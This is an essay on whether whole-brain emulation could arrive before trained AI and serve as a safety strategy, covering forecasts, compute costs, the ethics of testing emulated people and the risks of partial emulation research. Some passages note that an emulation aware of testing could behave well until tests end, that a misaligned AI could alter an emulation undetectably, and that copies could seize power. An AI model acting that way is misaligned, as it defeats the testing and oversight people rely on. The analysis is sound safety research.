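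How much this matters for simulating a brain depends on the level of detail. The largest supercomputers are nearly fast enough for a human brain modelled as spiking neurons, but a model that also tracks small molecules would need about a million times more computation. Byrnes's argument is very strong for the molecular model, but for the spiking-neuron model, the lack of data is a bigger obstacle than the lack of computing power. Researchers can't safely choose the simpler model, though, until they understand the brain well enough to know which details they can ignore.

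The 6502 also offers evidence about how much brain scans would teach AI developers. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the simulated chip, with complete data on every transistor. The methods revealed many patterns but gave no meaningful understanding of how the chip processes information. This fits Hanson's doubts about learning from tangled code. It also suggests that if emulation does require understanding, better scans alone won't provide it.

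### Dates for a human emulation

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimates when brain emulation might be developed. It draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this many times to get a spread of dates. AISafety.info gives the median as 2064.

Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of the field, gives a newer estimate in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). He thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, could arrive in three to eight years. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years.

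Neuroscientists in general expect it to take longer. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie surveyed 312 of them for a 2025 paper on how the brain stores memories. The respondents' median dates were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

| Forecast | Date for a human emulation |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's book (2014) | Technologies ready by very roughly mid-century |
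| Sandberg (2014) | Median of 2064 |
| Hanson (2016) | Within about a century |
| Surveyed neuroscientists (2025) | Median of 2125 |
| Schons (2026) | Late 2040s if all goes well, or 20 to 50 years later |

These forecasters don't all mean the same thing by "emulation". Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. It would not have any particular person's memories, so by the strict definition it wouldn't be a whole-brain emulation. A copy of a particular person would come later.

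Advanced AI could speed up the work, but probably not enough for emulation to catch up. Schons points out that the slowest steps involve handling brain tissue, which takes as long as the chemistry requires. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates how long the remaining work would take if a superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow. Learning how neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of laboratory neurons needs one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take 2 to 4 months. Scanning a human brain would take another 2 to 4, and only with tens of thousands of microscopes. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so the total is 7 to 20 months even if little goes wrong.

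According to the memo, the likely dates for emulation and for human-level AI barely overlap, although funding on the scale of AI's, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, would bring emulation forward considerably. Emulation's slow progress is therefore partly due to low spending, but the memo gives no indication that this will change before human-level AI arrives.

### De novo AI in December 2026

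By late 2026, general-purpose AI models could compete with specialized ones in some areas of science. That year, Tu found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the next amino acid in little-studied proteins better than the best open protein-only model. OpenAI's GPT-6 models had designed proteins that showed evidence of binding to their targets in laboratory tests. The closest thing to a whole-animal emulation was still a simulated worm that could move toward food.

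Hanson proposed an economic test instead of relying on demonstrations like these. He said the time to worry about AI displacing workers would be when AI earned a large share of what the world pays for labour and machines. When he wrote, that share was low and had been rising very slowly. Good laboratory results don't by themselves show that this has changed.

General-purpose models also do much worse when they have few examples. In the 2026 test by Zheng and colleagues, these models scored less than half as high as the specialized AlphaFold 3 on proteins without a similar known structure.

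None of this shows that de novo AI has reached human level on every kind of task. But it could take another 20 years to get there and still arrive at about the same time as the first human emulation on Schons's optimistic schedule. Hanson's forecast now looks very unlikely.

### The brain's computing power as a yardstick

Some forecasts of de novo AI start from the brain, which can make them look like forecasts of emulation. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying the number of neurons, the synapses per neuron, the signals per second and the bits in each signal:

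10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 ≈ 2.5 × 10^17, or roughly 10^17 operations per second.

He then asked when computers would be that fast, and warned that the trend in processor speeds might not hold for more than about 15 years.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy applied the same idea to training. If a brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second, then in roughly 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, a person's brain performs

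10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations.

Cotra made several guesses at how much computation it might take to train a human-level AI. For one of them, Cotra counted all the computation done by the brains of our evolutionary ancestors and got about 10^41 operations. Cotra then weighed these guesses against the falling price of computation and got a median date of about 2050, later revised to 2040.

These calculations use the brain only as a yardstick for how powerful a machine must be. They contain no wiring diagram or model of a neuron, and the machine they forecast need not resemble a brain. Similarly, an engineer might estimate how powerful a crane has to be from the number of labourers it will replace, without designing it to work like a labourer.

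The brain is a very imprecise guide to how much computation an AI needs. Cotra's two figures differ by a factor of 10^17. GPT-4, released in 2023, did not match an educated adult at everything, though outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the lifetime figure. Algorithms also improved faster than Cotra's report assumed, which probably made its dates too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the whole approach in 2021, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer little from the brain's total about what an AI will need. Such estimates were still useful for showing that human-level AI might be decades away rather than the centuries Hanson had expected, but they can't be used to predict when anyone could copy a brain.

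### What the scientific cases add

The cases in protein science, weather and other fields suggest an argument that trained AI should come first:

1. Learning tends to beat step-by-step simulation when examples are plentiful and people need only the output.
2. Human writing, and tasks whose results a computer can check, supply plentiful examples for much intellectual work.
3. Useful intelligence doesn't require reproducing a particular brain.

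The third premise is the most secure. Someone who wants a theorem proved doesn't need the memories of any particular mathematician. The premise fails only for people who want a copy of a particular person, because a model trained on everyone's writing can't substitute for that copy.

The first premise has exceptions, such as simple fluid flows, where standard solvers still outperform learned models because they are already accurate and fast. No brain simulation is accurate or fast. The second premise holds much better for some kinds of work than for others. A computer can check every step of a proof, so a model can practise on as many problems as its developers can supply. Nobody has a similar check for whether a research proposal is good, so models can't practise on proposals in the same way.

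One objection is that building an AI is an engineering goal, while the scientific cases were prediction tasks. AlphaFold had to find the one shape a given protein takes, but an AI developer can use any system that does the job. This difference weakens the analogy, but it mostly favours training, because a goal that many designs can meet is easier to reach than one with a single right answer. It also means the scientific cases leave out part of how AI succeeds. A model that only imitated human writing would have trouble going beyond what people know. Developers get further by letting models attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that pass a check, and AlphaFold's training had nothing quite like that.

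There are also only seven cases, and people picked them partly because they were interesting. They aren't independent either, since Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, GraphCast and CellGemma. The same analogy would have given a forecaster little reason to bet on learning in 2016, when Hanson published *The Age of Em*. Physical models still led in weather forecasting then, and even the winners of the CASP protein contest were far from accurate. AlphaFold 2 didn't win that contest until late 2020, when GPT-3 was already out.

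AI's progress is much better evidence about which path arrives first than any analogy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with even odds between trained AI and emulation. They judge AI's lead over emulation to be 50 times as likely if trained AI arrives first as if emulation does, which raises their confidence in trained AI to 98%. If they judge the scientific record to be twice as likely if trained AI arrives first, their confidence rises only to 99%. Even that increase is too large, because the same advances in networks and chips produced both the scientific successes and the language models, so the two pieces of evidence overlap.

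The analogy is more useful for predicting where trained AI will be weak than which path will arrive first. It suggests that progress will be slowest on work with few examples and no reliable way to check the answer. The poor results of general-purpose models on unfamiliar proteins fit the prediction about few examples.

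## Emulation first as a safety strategy

Trained AI will probably arrive before emulation, so anyone who wants emulation first has to change that order. Some researchers have argued for trying to do so because they think an emulated person would be easier to trust than a machine trained from scratch. Emulation could arrive before advanced AI in an open race, during an agreed pause in AI development, or after advanced AI, with its help. These are separate strategies, and a strong objection to one is often a weak objection to another.

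### The case for emulated researchers

Salamon's talk, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, starts from the danger of a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Most ways of rearranging the world on a large scale would kill people, and the possible goals of machines vary far more than those of animals. An emulation copies a particular person, goals included, so it would start with human values without anyone having to write them down.

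Salamon didn't think a world with emulations would be stable, because emulated researchers could build advanced AI faster than biological ones. Such a world would either build it or somehow stop the research for good. The idea was to have emulations do the AI research because they might do it more safely. If one country developed emulation four years before its rivals, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, and its emulations ran 1,000 times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of working time before anyone caught up. The project running them could also restart the same person from a saved copy many times to test how they behave in a role before giving it to them.

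Eth argues that mistakes with emulations would do less damage. Brains tolerate small faults, and psychologists already have ways to screen people for antisocial tendencies. Billions of human-level minds already exist and none has taken over the world, so one more should not be an immediate threat, whereas a new AI might quickly become far more capable than any person. Emulations could also help train AI on human values by giving feedback much faster than biological people can.

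In 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, held a workshop on speeding up emulation, chaired by Anders Sandberg. According to the workshop, people had started to expect advanced AI sooner, which made them more worried about safety and more interested in developing emulation first. If AI does arrive sooner, there is also less time to do that. At the workshop, a researcher known as davidad presented a plan to upload AI safety researchers and run the uploads faster than human speed. The organiser of a later discussion, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), called the plan "huge if true".

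### Bostrom's two transitions

In *Superintelligence*, as Eth reports, Nick Bostrom objects that emulation would not remove the danger from de novo AI. He argues that the brain's design limits how far anyone can improve an emulation, so de novo AI would eventually be more powerful. Humanity would then have to get through a second dangerous transition after emulation, whereas if AI came first and went well, emulation could follow with little further risk.

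Let a be the risk of catastrophe if people build advanced AI without emulations, e the risk from the arrival of emulations, and b the risk from AI that emulations then help to build. Emulation first is safer if

(1 − e) × (1 − b) > 1 − a.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 20% and e is 5%. The right side is then 0.80, so b must be below 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 16%. Emulations would have to cut the risk from AI by about a fifth just to offset the risk they add.

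Eth thinks they could easily do better than that. He expects most of the danger to lie in the later shift to AI, and says that if a team of fast, able and carefully chosen emulations couldn't make that shift safe, biological people would be even less likely to. He also concedes that it would be an important problem if companies copied whichever emulations earned the most, as in Hanson's *The Age of Em*, and that hard competition could then push firms to skip safeguards. Salamon adds that a group of copies of one person could seize power.

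The inequality also assumes that an attempt at emulation succeeds. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a complete emulation would be very helpful but argues that partial results are much more likely and would mainly speed up AI.

### Racing AI

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo posted on LessWrong in April 2026, gives the most detailed estimate of whether emulation could arrive in time. Its author posts as "djbinder" and appears to be Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (MATS profile, *Damon Binder*). Anthropic's AI model Claude largely drafted the appendices, which contain most of the detailed cost estimates, and Binder calls the estimates rough.

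Binder assumes that emulation won't come before advanced AI and asks how soon it could follow. AI would make some work, such as tracing neurons through images, almost free, but the laboratory work would still take 7 to 20 months.

Binder rounds the shortest total to "roughly 6 months at the very optimistic end" but thinks over a year is more realistic. The six-month schedule requires about $10 billion of equipment, simulations that can replace most of the experiments, and success on the first attempt.

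The team could not easily skip testing the method on mice first, because scanning destroys the brain. If the team later found it had missed an important molecule, it could not scan the same brain again. A careful project might also want to test the method on monkeys.

The rules for how neurons change are the least certain part. To learn them by experiment, a laboratory would grow neurons, stimulate them, wait, then preserve them and measure their molecules. Each measurement shows one neuron at one moment. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and 100 million measurements might cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed. Nobody has yet worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron.

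Simulation is the alternative, but as with proteins, it takes a lot of computation. Simulating ten seconds of one chain of chemical signals inside a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse, took about 2,400 processor-core hours. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many more molecules, so Binder estimates that one useful simulation would cost between $20,000 and $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a physical measurement. A very capable AI might find much faster ways to simulate the spine, but it could not make neurons grow in a day.

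Binder's schedule may still be too short for the safety strategy, which needs emulated people who remain themselves over long periods of work. Testing whether an emulation stays sane for a year of its own time means running it for that year, which adds 2.4 months at five times human speed, the rate Binder considers about the maximum.

In an open race, AI developers would spend all this time improving AI that could already do a neuroscientist's work. Emulations would arrive too late to help with the early decisions about that AI. This would be true even if the schedule were wrong by a factor of two, which makes timing the best argument against trying to race.

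### The cost of running one emulation

Binder estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that forecasters often use as a unit of AI computing power. This comes from a model with 170 trillion synapses, updated 10,000 times a second with about 8 operations each:

1.7 × 10^14 × 10^4 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second.

An H100 can do about 67 trillion operations of this kind per second, so the arithmetic alone would take about 209,000 chips. But most neurons in the cortex fire only 1 to 5 times a second, and more than 99.9% of these updates would change nothing. If the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives and stores numbers less precisely, about 5,000 chips can do the arithmetic.

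The limit is then memory, because the chips must store the state of every synapse whether or not it is active. At about 20 bytes per synapse and 80 gigabytes per chip, this takes

1.7 × 10^14 × 20 ÷ (8 × 10^10) ≈ 42,500 chips.

That is close to Binder's pessimistic figure. The central figure of 20,000 depends on engineers also being able to delete many of the weakest synapses without changing the person. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain simulation. According to the appendix, the variables used in learning may also need full precision, which would raise the memory to about 4.5 petabytes (4.5 million gigabytes). The table uses Binder's price of $2 per chip-hour.

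| Assumption | Memory (petabytes) | H100s | Cost per hour | Cost per hour of thought at 5 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many weak synapses deleted | 1 | 10,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Some weak synapses deleted | 2 | 20,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| None deleted | 3.5 | 40,000 | $80,000 | $16,000 |
| None deleted, learning variables at full precision | 4.5 | 56,000 | $112,000 | $22,400 |

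The hardware cost depends mostly on the number of synapses, the memory each one needs, and the price of memory. Some estimates put the human brain at 1,000 trillion synapses, which at 20 bytes per synapse would raise the requirement to 250,000 chips. If an emulation also had to track small molecules, the memory estimate in the 2008 roadmap would require 12.5 million chips. Chips with more memory would reduce these numbers. Firing rates and the speed of arithmetic matter much less, because the chips could do more arithmetic than the emulation needs.

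Speed has a separate limit because the simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds per step. Running at five times human speed allows 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. Ten times human speed allows only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the calculation. More chips would help a little, but at 100 times human speed a step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

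This badly weakens Salamon's example. At five times human speed, a four-year lead gives 20 years of work instead of 4,000. A machine built for the purpose might be much faster, as Anton was for molecular dynamics, but someone would have to design and build it first.

A large government could afford to run emulations, though they would be far more expensive than human workers. Binder uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026, and 1% of these could run 20 emulations. At five times human speed, they would do as much work as 100 people who never stopped, for about $7 billion a year. People paid $200 an hour could work the same number of hours for a fortieth of the price, and the same chips could run at least 25,000 copies of a large AI model, so nobody would choose emulations for ordinary work. But the $7 billion a year might be worth spending if copies of a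 few exceptional people could do safety work that nobody else could do or be trusted with.

### Emulation during a pause

Because emulation would arrive late in a race to build advanced AI, Binder thinks the strongest argument for funding it now depends on a worldwide pause on AI. If the pause lasts until emulations are ready, they can help decide what happens next. Early funding helps only if emulations would otherwise arrive just after the pause collapses, and the funding gets them ready just before it does.

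Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The probability that it still holds after t months is e^(−ht). If emulation takes T months and early funding makes it arrive D months sooner, funding makes the difference when the pause collapses between month T − D and month T. The probability of that is

e^(−h(T − D)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hD e^(−hT)

when D is small. A very stable pause would last until emulation arrived anyway, and a very unstable one would collapse too early in either case, so the benefit is largest somewhere in between. To find that point, set the derivative with respect to h to zero:

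D e^(−hT) (1 − hT) = 0, so h = 1/T.

The benefit is greatest when the pause lasts T months on average, and it is then D/(eT). Binder takes T as 12 months and D as 0.3 months, for early funding of $100 million:

0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.009, or about 0.9%.

Binder lowers this to 0.3%, because the pause probably won't have the ideal length. The memo then assumes a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle and a 10% chance that politics allows a pause, and that emulations would lower existential risk by 10 percentage points if they arrive in time. Multiplying all four numbers gives a 3-in-a-million reduction in existential risk for $100 million.

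These last three numbers are little more than guesses, but the result depends just as much on D. If early funding saved all 12 months, emulations would be ready when the pause began. The short formula doesn't work for such a large D, but the exact one gives a 63% chance that early funding makes the difference, for a pause lasting 12 months on average. The table shows other cases, each with the pause length that most favours early funding.

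| Time to emulation without early funding | Time saved | Largest chance that it makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.3 months | 0.9% |
| 24 months | 12 months | 25% |
| 36 months | 12 months | 15% |
| 20 years | 12 months | 1.9% |

Saving a year could therefore make early funding at least 16 times as valuable as Binder estimates, if emulation would otherwise take only two or three years. But in Binder's schedule, everything before the human scan takes 5 to 16 months, so to save a year, early funding would have to pay for most of that work, including a method that already works on mice. Binder expects all the field's work before advanced AI to save only half a month if AI arrives in 3 years, or 3 months if it arrives in 20 years, because AI would soon redo most of it better. Binder may be too pessimistic about animal experiments, which AI can't speed up much. But $100 million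 would not pay for a working mouse emulation, which Max Schons expects to cost about $1 billion.

Under the formula, emulations also count as a success as soon as they arrive. If they then need a year to do anything useful, the pause has to last 24 months instead of 12, and Binder's 0.9% falls to about 0.5%.

The last row of the table covers a pause that starts before AI can do the research. Emulation might then take decades, so saving one year matters little. Knight Lee accepts this in *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* (2025), which Lee calls very speculative. The proposal would avoid brain scans by simulating how a nervous system grows from an embryo, using a chain of learned models that each imitate a more detailed simulation. Lee expects it to succeed only if work on superintelligence stops for a long time. A reader pointed out that a general pause on AI would also stop the successors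 of AlphaFold, which the plan needs. Lee replied that the pause should cover only the most capable general-purpose models.

A long pause does improve emulation's position. Emulation would no longer have to arrive before advanced AI or compete with it on price. Researchers could also work up from small animals, checking each step. Lee would start with roundworms and compare every stage with real animals, partly to make sure that the simulated ones weren't suffering. Memory tests on trained animals, like those in the 2008 roadmap, would catch many errors in the rules for learning, but animal tests can't establish whether an emulated person would keep their promises.

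However, Lee's method would lose the advantage of copying someone people already trust. Because it doesn't scan anyone, it would produce a new person, who would have to grow up. At five times human speed, that person would take four years to reach age 20.

### Whether the copy stays the same person

Everyone in this debate agrees that a perfect emulation of a person's brain would start with that person's values. Bostrom expected a distorted, roughly human mind to come before a faithful one, and errors in how the emulation models learning are a likely source of the distortion.

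Eth is right that brains tolerate damage, since people who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. But Binder points out that small chemical changes can alter how people learn and feel. Some antidepressants change how people process emotions, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) make it harder to form new memories, and a difference of one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects thinking. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore seem normal at first and then slowly change, like someone who has taken a drug for years. An interview on the first day would not reveal this, and freezing the synapses to prevent it would also stop the emulation from learning anything new.

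Even a perfect emulation would be in a situation no person has faced. It could be copied, paused, restarted or sped up, and it might have great influence over the future. Eth's point that no human-level mind has taken over the world is weaker for emulations, because none of those minds could make thousands of copies of itself. Many people who are honest in ordinary life have never had much power, so their record is weak evidence of what they would do with it.

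Binder also argues that developers can see more of what happens inside an AI model than inside an emulation, and will have tested it more. The first claim is not clearly true, since a program that runs an emulation can record every neuron. But complete recordings of the 6502 chip taught researchers little about how it worked, and an emulated brain would be far harder to understand. Developers can also retrain an AI model, while nobody knows how to change one of a person's values without changing others.

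This matters most for plans to make an emulation much more intelligent. Lee suggests that one volunteer could become slightly smarter while the other emulations watched for signs of trouble. He argues that even a modified human would be closer to human values than an AI trained to solve problems for reward. A reader objected that emulations could still change themselves until they were no longer much like people. The reader added that emulations may also come to value life differently if people regularly start and delete copies. Lee agreed that people should save copies instead of killing them.

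Lee's comparison with AI is reasonable as far as motives go. A copied person at least starts with ordinary human concerns, and nobody can be sure of that with an AI. But the strategy also needs those motives to survive errors in the copying, years of isolation and perhaps several rounds of enhancement, and nobody has evidence about whether they would survive any of these.

### What testing would do to an emulated person

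Developers could reduce these doubts by testing emulations as thoroughly as they test AI models, but much of that testing would be cruel if an emulation has a human mind.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary emulation called Emma. In the story, governments ban more advanced AI models after a series of disasters in the 2030s. By 2080, emulation looks like the best route to human-level AI, and the ban doesn't cover it. A company combines scans of thousands of volunteers into one mind and adjusts it by trial and error until it can think coherently.

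The company then makes Emma safe by familiar methods. It lets her believe she has escaped, to see what she does, and erases her memory after each test. When she has an unwanted thought, it causes her stress or fear until she stops having such thoughts. It rolls her back to an earlier state whenever she becomes less productive, and deletes many versions of her. Finally, it sells copies, including special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

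Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which this probably wrongs her:

- creating her for the company's purposes
- destroying her copies
- making her suffer
- deceiving her
- brainwashing her
- watching her constantly
- making her work without fair pay or free consent
- confining her
- limiting her abilities
- denying her any political voice

Several of these problems follow directly from the need for safety. An emulation that knows it is being tested can behave well until the test is over, so testing it realistically requires deceiving it. Salamon's plan to restart people from saved copies and test them repeatedly has the same problem, though Salamon said that moral objections might prevent it.

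The company could argue that giving Emma a pleasant life would make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad answer that a later kindness doesn't cancel a wrong, and that a good life for one copy does nothing for one the company has deleted. The company also can't easily plead self-defence, since it created the danger by making her. They think developers should delay creating such minds until they have an ethical method, though they don't claim that one is impossible.

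A real project could avoid some of these wrongs by copying a single volunteer who had agreed to the tests in advance, a choice Emma never had. But the volunteer would be agreeing on behalf of copies who might later change their minds, and a copy's own agreement means little if the project has altered its mind to make it agree. The volunteer would also have to die for the scan, or at least stop living as a biological person.

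Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious. In the story, scientists have strong evidence that Emma is, but Bradley and Saad think their own argument holds with much weaker evidence. Doubt about consciousness doesn't help the safety strategy much, because the strategy relies on the emulation being like a human in the ways that matter for trust, and a closer likeness is a stronger reason to treat it as a person. If a project needs to test and correct an emulation as heavily as Emma's makers do, it can't claim that copying a human made the emulation safe from the start.

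The story also shows how a pause could go wrong. If the pause covers only trained AI, companies may race each other to emulation instead, under the same pressure to cut corners. A pause meant to give emulation time would need rules for emulation too.

### Emulation after advanced AI

Salamon also raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI could build the first emulations, which would then help design a more sophisticated AI. This version best fits Binder's schedule, in which AI also comes first. But people would have to trust the AI's work on the brain before they could trust the emulated person it produced. An AI with bad aims could alter the emulation in ways that no early test would reveal. And a well-behaved AI capable of all this research might be able to help with safety directly.

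Emulations might still be a useful source of information about human values, though Binder doubts that they would add much in the first stages. Language models have already learned a great deal about values from human writing, and researchers can interview people, which, unlike emulating them, does not require killing them. People also differ, so one emulation would not represent them all.

Binder's memo does not assess what emulations might be worth in the longer term, for instance in helping humanity think at length about what it wants. If advanced AI has arrived safely by then, people can take decades to get the copying right, because they are not in a race or relying on a pause that is about to collapse. Bostrom seems to have preferred this order, with emulation coming after the most dangerous transition. It avoids most of the objections about time and cost, but biological people and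 the AI systems they already have would still have to make the first advanced AI safe.

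## Risks and uses of partial brain emulation

Most emulation projects would probably stop well short of a whole brain. They would leave behind a *partial brain emulation*, a program (or the knowledge needed to write one) that reproduces only some working parts of a brain. It could be a model of one neuron that stays accurate for days, or a working piece of cortex. Such results might be more useful to AI developers than to anyone trying to build a trustworthy emulated person.

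### The argument that emulation research does harm

The fullest version of this worry is the 2026 LessWrong essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. Its author posts as TsviBT and appears to be Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who would welcome a complete human emulation and thinks it could help prevent a catastrophe from AI. The objection is to the research that has to come first. It has five premises:

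1. Some parts of the brain are much harder to measure and model than others, so researchers will reproduce some of them long before they can reproduce all of them.
2. A partial result that is a big step toward a human mind must contain something that makes human brains powerful.
3. AI developers can use that piece without the rest, because they can fill the gaps by training.
4. A trustworthy person needs nearly every part to be right.
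5. A project this large can't keep its findings secret for the many years it would take.

Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems would do harm, and that only a nearly complete solution would do good. Suppose a project has probability p of producing a complete emulation worth G, and probability q of stalling partway and doing harm H. The project is worth starting only if pG > qH. If p were 2% and q were 30%, which are invented numbers, G would have to be more than 15 times H.

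The third and fourth premises depend on the fact that developers training a network can easily test whether it does a task better but have no good test for whether it has become more human. An emulation project that lacks the brain's real learning rules might train substitutes for them. Benson-Tilsen imagines the emulation behaving just like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly becoming alien as the substitute rules change it.

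A project could try to avoid the danger by copying a brain without studying how it works. Benson-Tilsen doubts this would work, and points out that anyone able to copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex and train it. The project could instead leave out learning, but a person who can't learn would be about as useful as a current language model.

The essay also lists ways it could be wrong. An emulation without learning might turn out to be easy and useful. AI developers might find partial emulations much harder to use than the essay assumes. Mapping the brain's wiring might do more good than harm. Another group might discover the brain's learning methods first, leaving little for an emulation project to reveal. Benson-Tilsen names two well-funded candidates, Flourish and Astera Neuro. Flourish, according to the essay, has $500 million and is looking for the brain's "core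 algorithm". Benson-Tilsen also admits being far from an expert in neuroscience.

The record of brain modelling supports the first premise, since fly researchers had a model that could predict feeding circuits when they had none that could learn. The third premise has much less support. Lappalainen and colleagues used training to fill the gaps in their fly vision model, but ordinary networks could already detect motion. Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, and says this is because neuroscientists haven't yet found much worth taking.

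### About a day for $100 million

Damon Binder's memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, tries to quantify the harm. An appendix sorts 20 major advances in deep learning by how much neuroscience contributed to them. It contributed a lot to two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. Five had a weak connection to neuroscience, and 13, including the transformer design behind language models, had none.

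Binder puts neuroscience's future share of AI progress at about 3% on average, and thinks the likeliest figure is zero. If F is that share and S is the yearly spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, then an investment of $100 million brings advanced AI forward by

F × ($100 million ÷ S) years.

The estimate doesn't depend on the number of years until advanced AI. A longer wait gives neuroscience more AI progress to contribute to, but it also makes the $100 million a smaller share of total spending, and the two effects cancel. If $100 million is 7% of a year's spending, the result is 0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days. The memo's range is 0.2 to 4 days.

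An average this small can hide a large risk. The top of the range corresponds to a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea and brings advanced AI forward by five years. On those assumptions, the four-day average comes from about a 1 in 500 chance that advanced AI arrives five years sooner.

Binder and Benson-Tilsen disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Binder estimates how much an ordinary $100 million of neuroscience funding would advance AI, and that sum would not pay for a mouse emulation. Benson-Tilsen describes a project that gets close to emulating a human brain, and neuroscience's past share of AI progress is weak evidence about what such a project would do. Some people in the field do hope that emulation will produce ideas useful for AI. Schons describes emulations as a tool for studying "the computational solutions nature has arrived at" so that people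 can use them elsewhere.

At present, AI seems to help neuroscience more than neuroscience helps AI. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping brains. One reader of the essay argued that AI companies have no trouble improving their models. If governments ban AI research, the reader said, leaks won't matter, and if they don't, the companies will reach advanced AI without help from neuroscience.

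One of Benson-Tilsen's two answers was that people want an emulation because it could do something that AI can't, so this ability would exist in a computer, where others could copy it, before the emulation was finished. This argument counts against plans for an emulation that makes itself superhumanly intelligent. It is weaker if people want an emulation for its values, since AI might already have all the abilities involved.

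The other answer was that leaks would matter during a ban, because authorities would struggle to stop small-scale theoretical research, and emulation projects would keep supplying it with ideas. This seems right, and it is a problem for the emulation-first strategy. Emulation has its best chance of being useful during a pause, but with most other AI research stopped, neuroscience could account for far more than 3% of the remaining progress.

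### Mapping the wiring

Steven Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects aiming at complete human emulation. But he strongly supports connectomics, the mapping of neurons and their connections, for reasons he gave in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023).

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn and parts that steer. The cortex is the main learning part, and its design is fairly uniform. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate drives. Some make pain feel bad or food feel good, and Byrnes thinks that others underlie friendship and compassion. He wants researchers to understand these drives before anyone works out how the cortex learns, because otherwise people could build a brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

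A wiring map should help much more with understanding the drives than with understanding the cortex. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has already learned, much as a list of a trained network's parameters does, and reveals little about how the cortex learns. Scientists already have tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of it. The steering regions contain a few thousand groups of neurons, and Byrnes estimates that laboratories carefully study about ten more each year. At that rate, studying 2,000 groups would take 200 years. A map would help researchers choose which groups to study, though it would not identify the neurons responsible for compassion.

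Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They object that existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, but Marblestone and Payne think this training may leave a model's internal drives unchanged. They hope the brain's reward circuits will suggest better things to reward.

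Benson-Tilsen replies that a whole-brain map includes the cortex, so once someone published a working mouse emulation, others could multiply its cortex many times over and train the result. Benson-Tilsen also holds that a very capable mind changes deeply as it gains knowledge, and therefore doubts that research can explain what such a mind will do without addressing how intelligence works.

Byrnes's argument about the cortex is fairly convincing, given how little researchers learned about the 6502 chip from its complete wiring diagram. His argument about the benefits depends more on what kind of AI people build. In 2023 he expected language models to level off before they could transform the world, and brain-like AI to follow. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and it isn't clear that anyone could learn how to train one by studying a circuit from the hypothalamus. The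 map may also come late, since Byrnes has in mind a basic human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 if money is short.

The table shows where the three writers differ on matters of fact.

| Question | Benson-Tilsen | Byrnes | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a serious attempt at human emulation help AI developers before it succeeded? | Yes, dangerously | Yes | By about a day for each $100 million |
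| Would a wiring map alone help them? | Possibly | Very little | No separate estimate |
| Would the map make AI safer? | Probably not much | Quite possibly | Perhaps, and without a finished emulation |
| When will human-level AI arrive? | Probably more than 20 years from now | Probably within 20 years | Probably within 5 to 10 years |
| Could society delay it for long? | Plausibly, through treaties and social pressure | Very unlikely | About a 10% chance of a worldwide pause |

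The last two rows explain much of the dispute over mapping. Someone who thinks AI is decades away and can be delayed further could lose a lot of time from even a small leak. Byrnes expects AI sooner and sees little chance of delaying it, so he accepts a small risk of speeding it up in return for knowledge that might make it safer.

### Cheaper copies of an emulation

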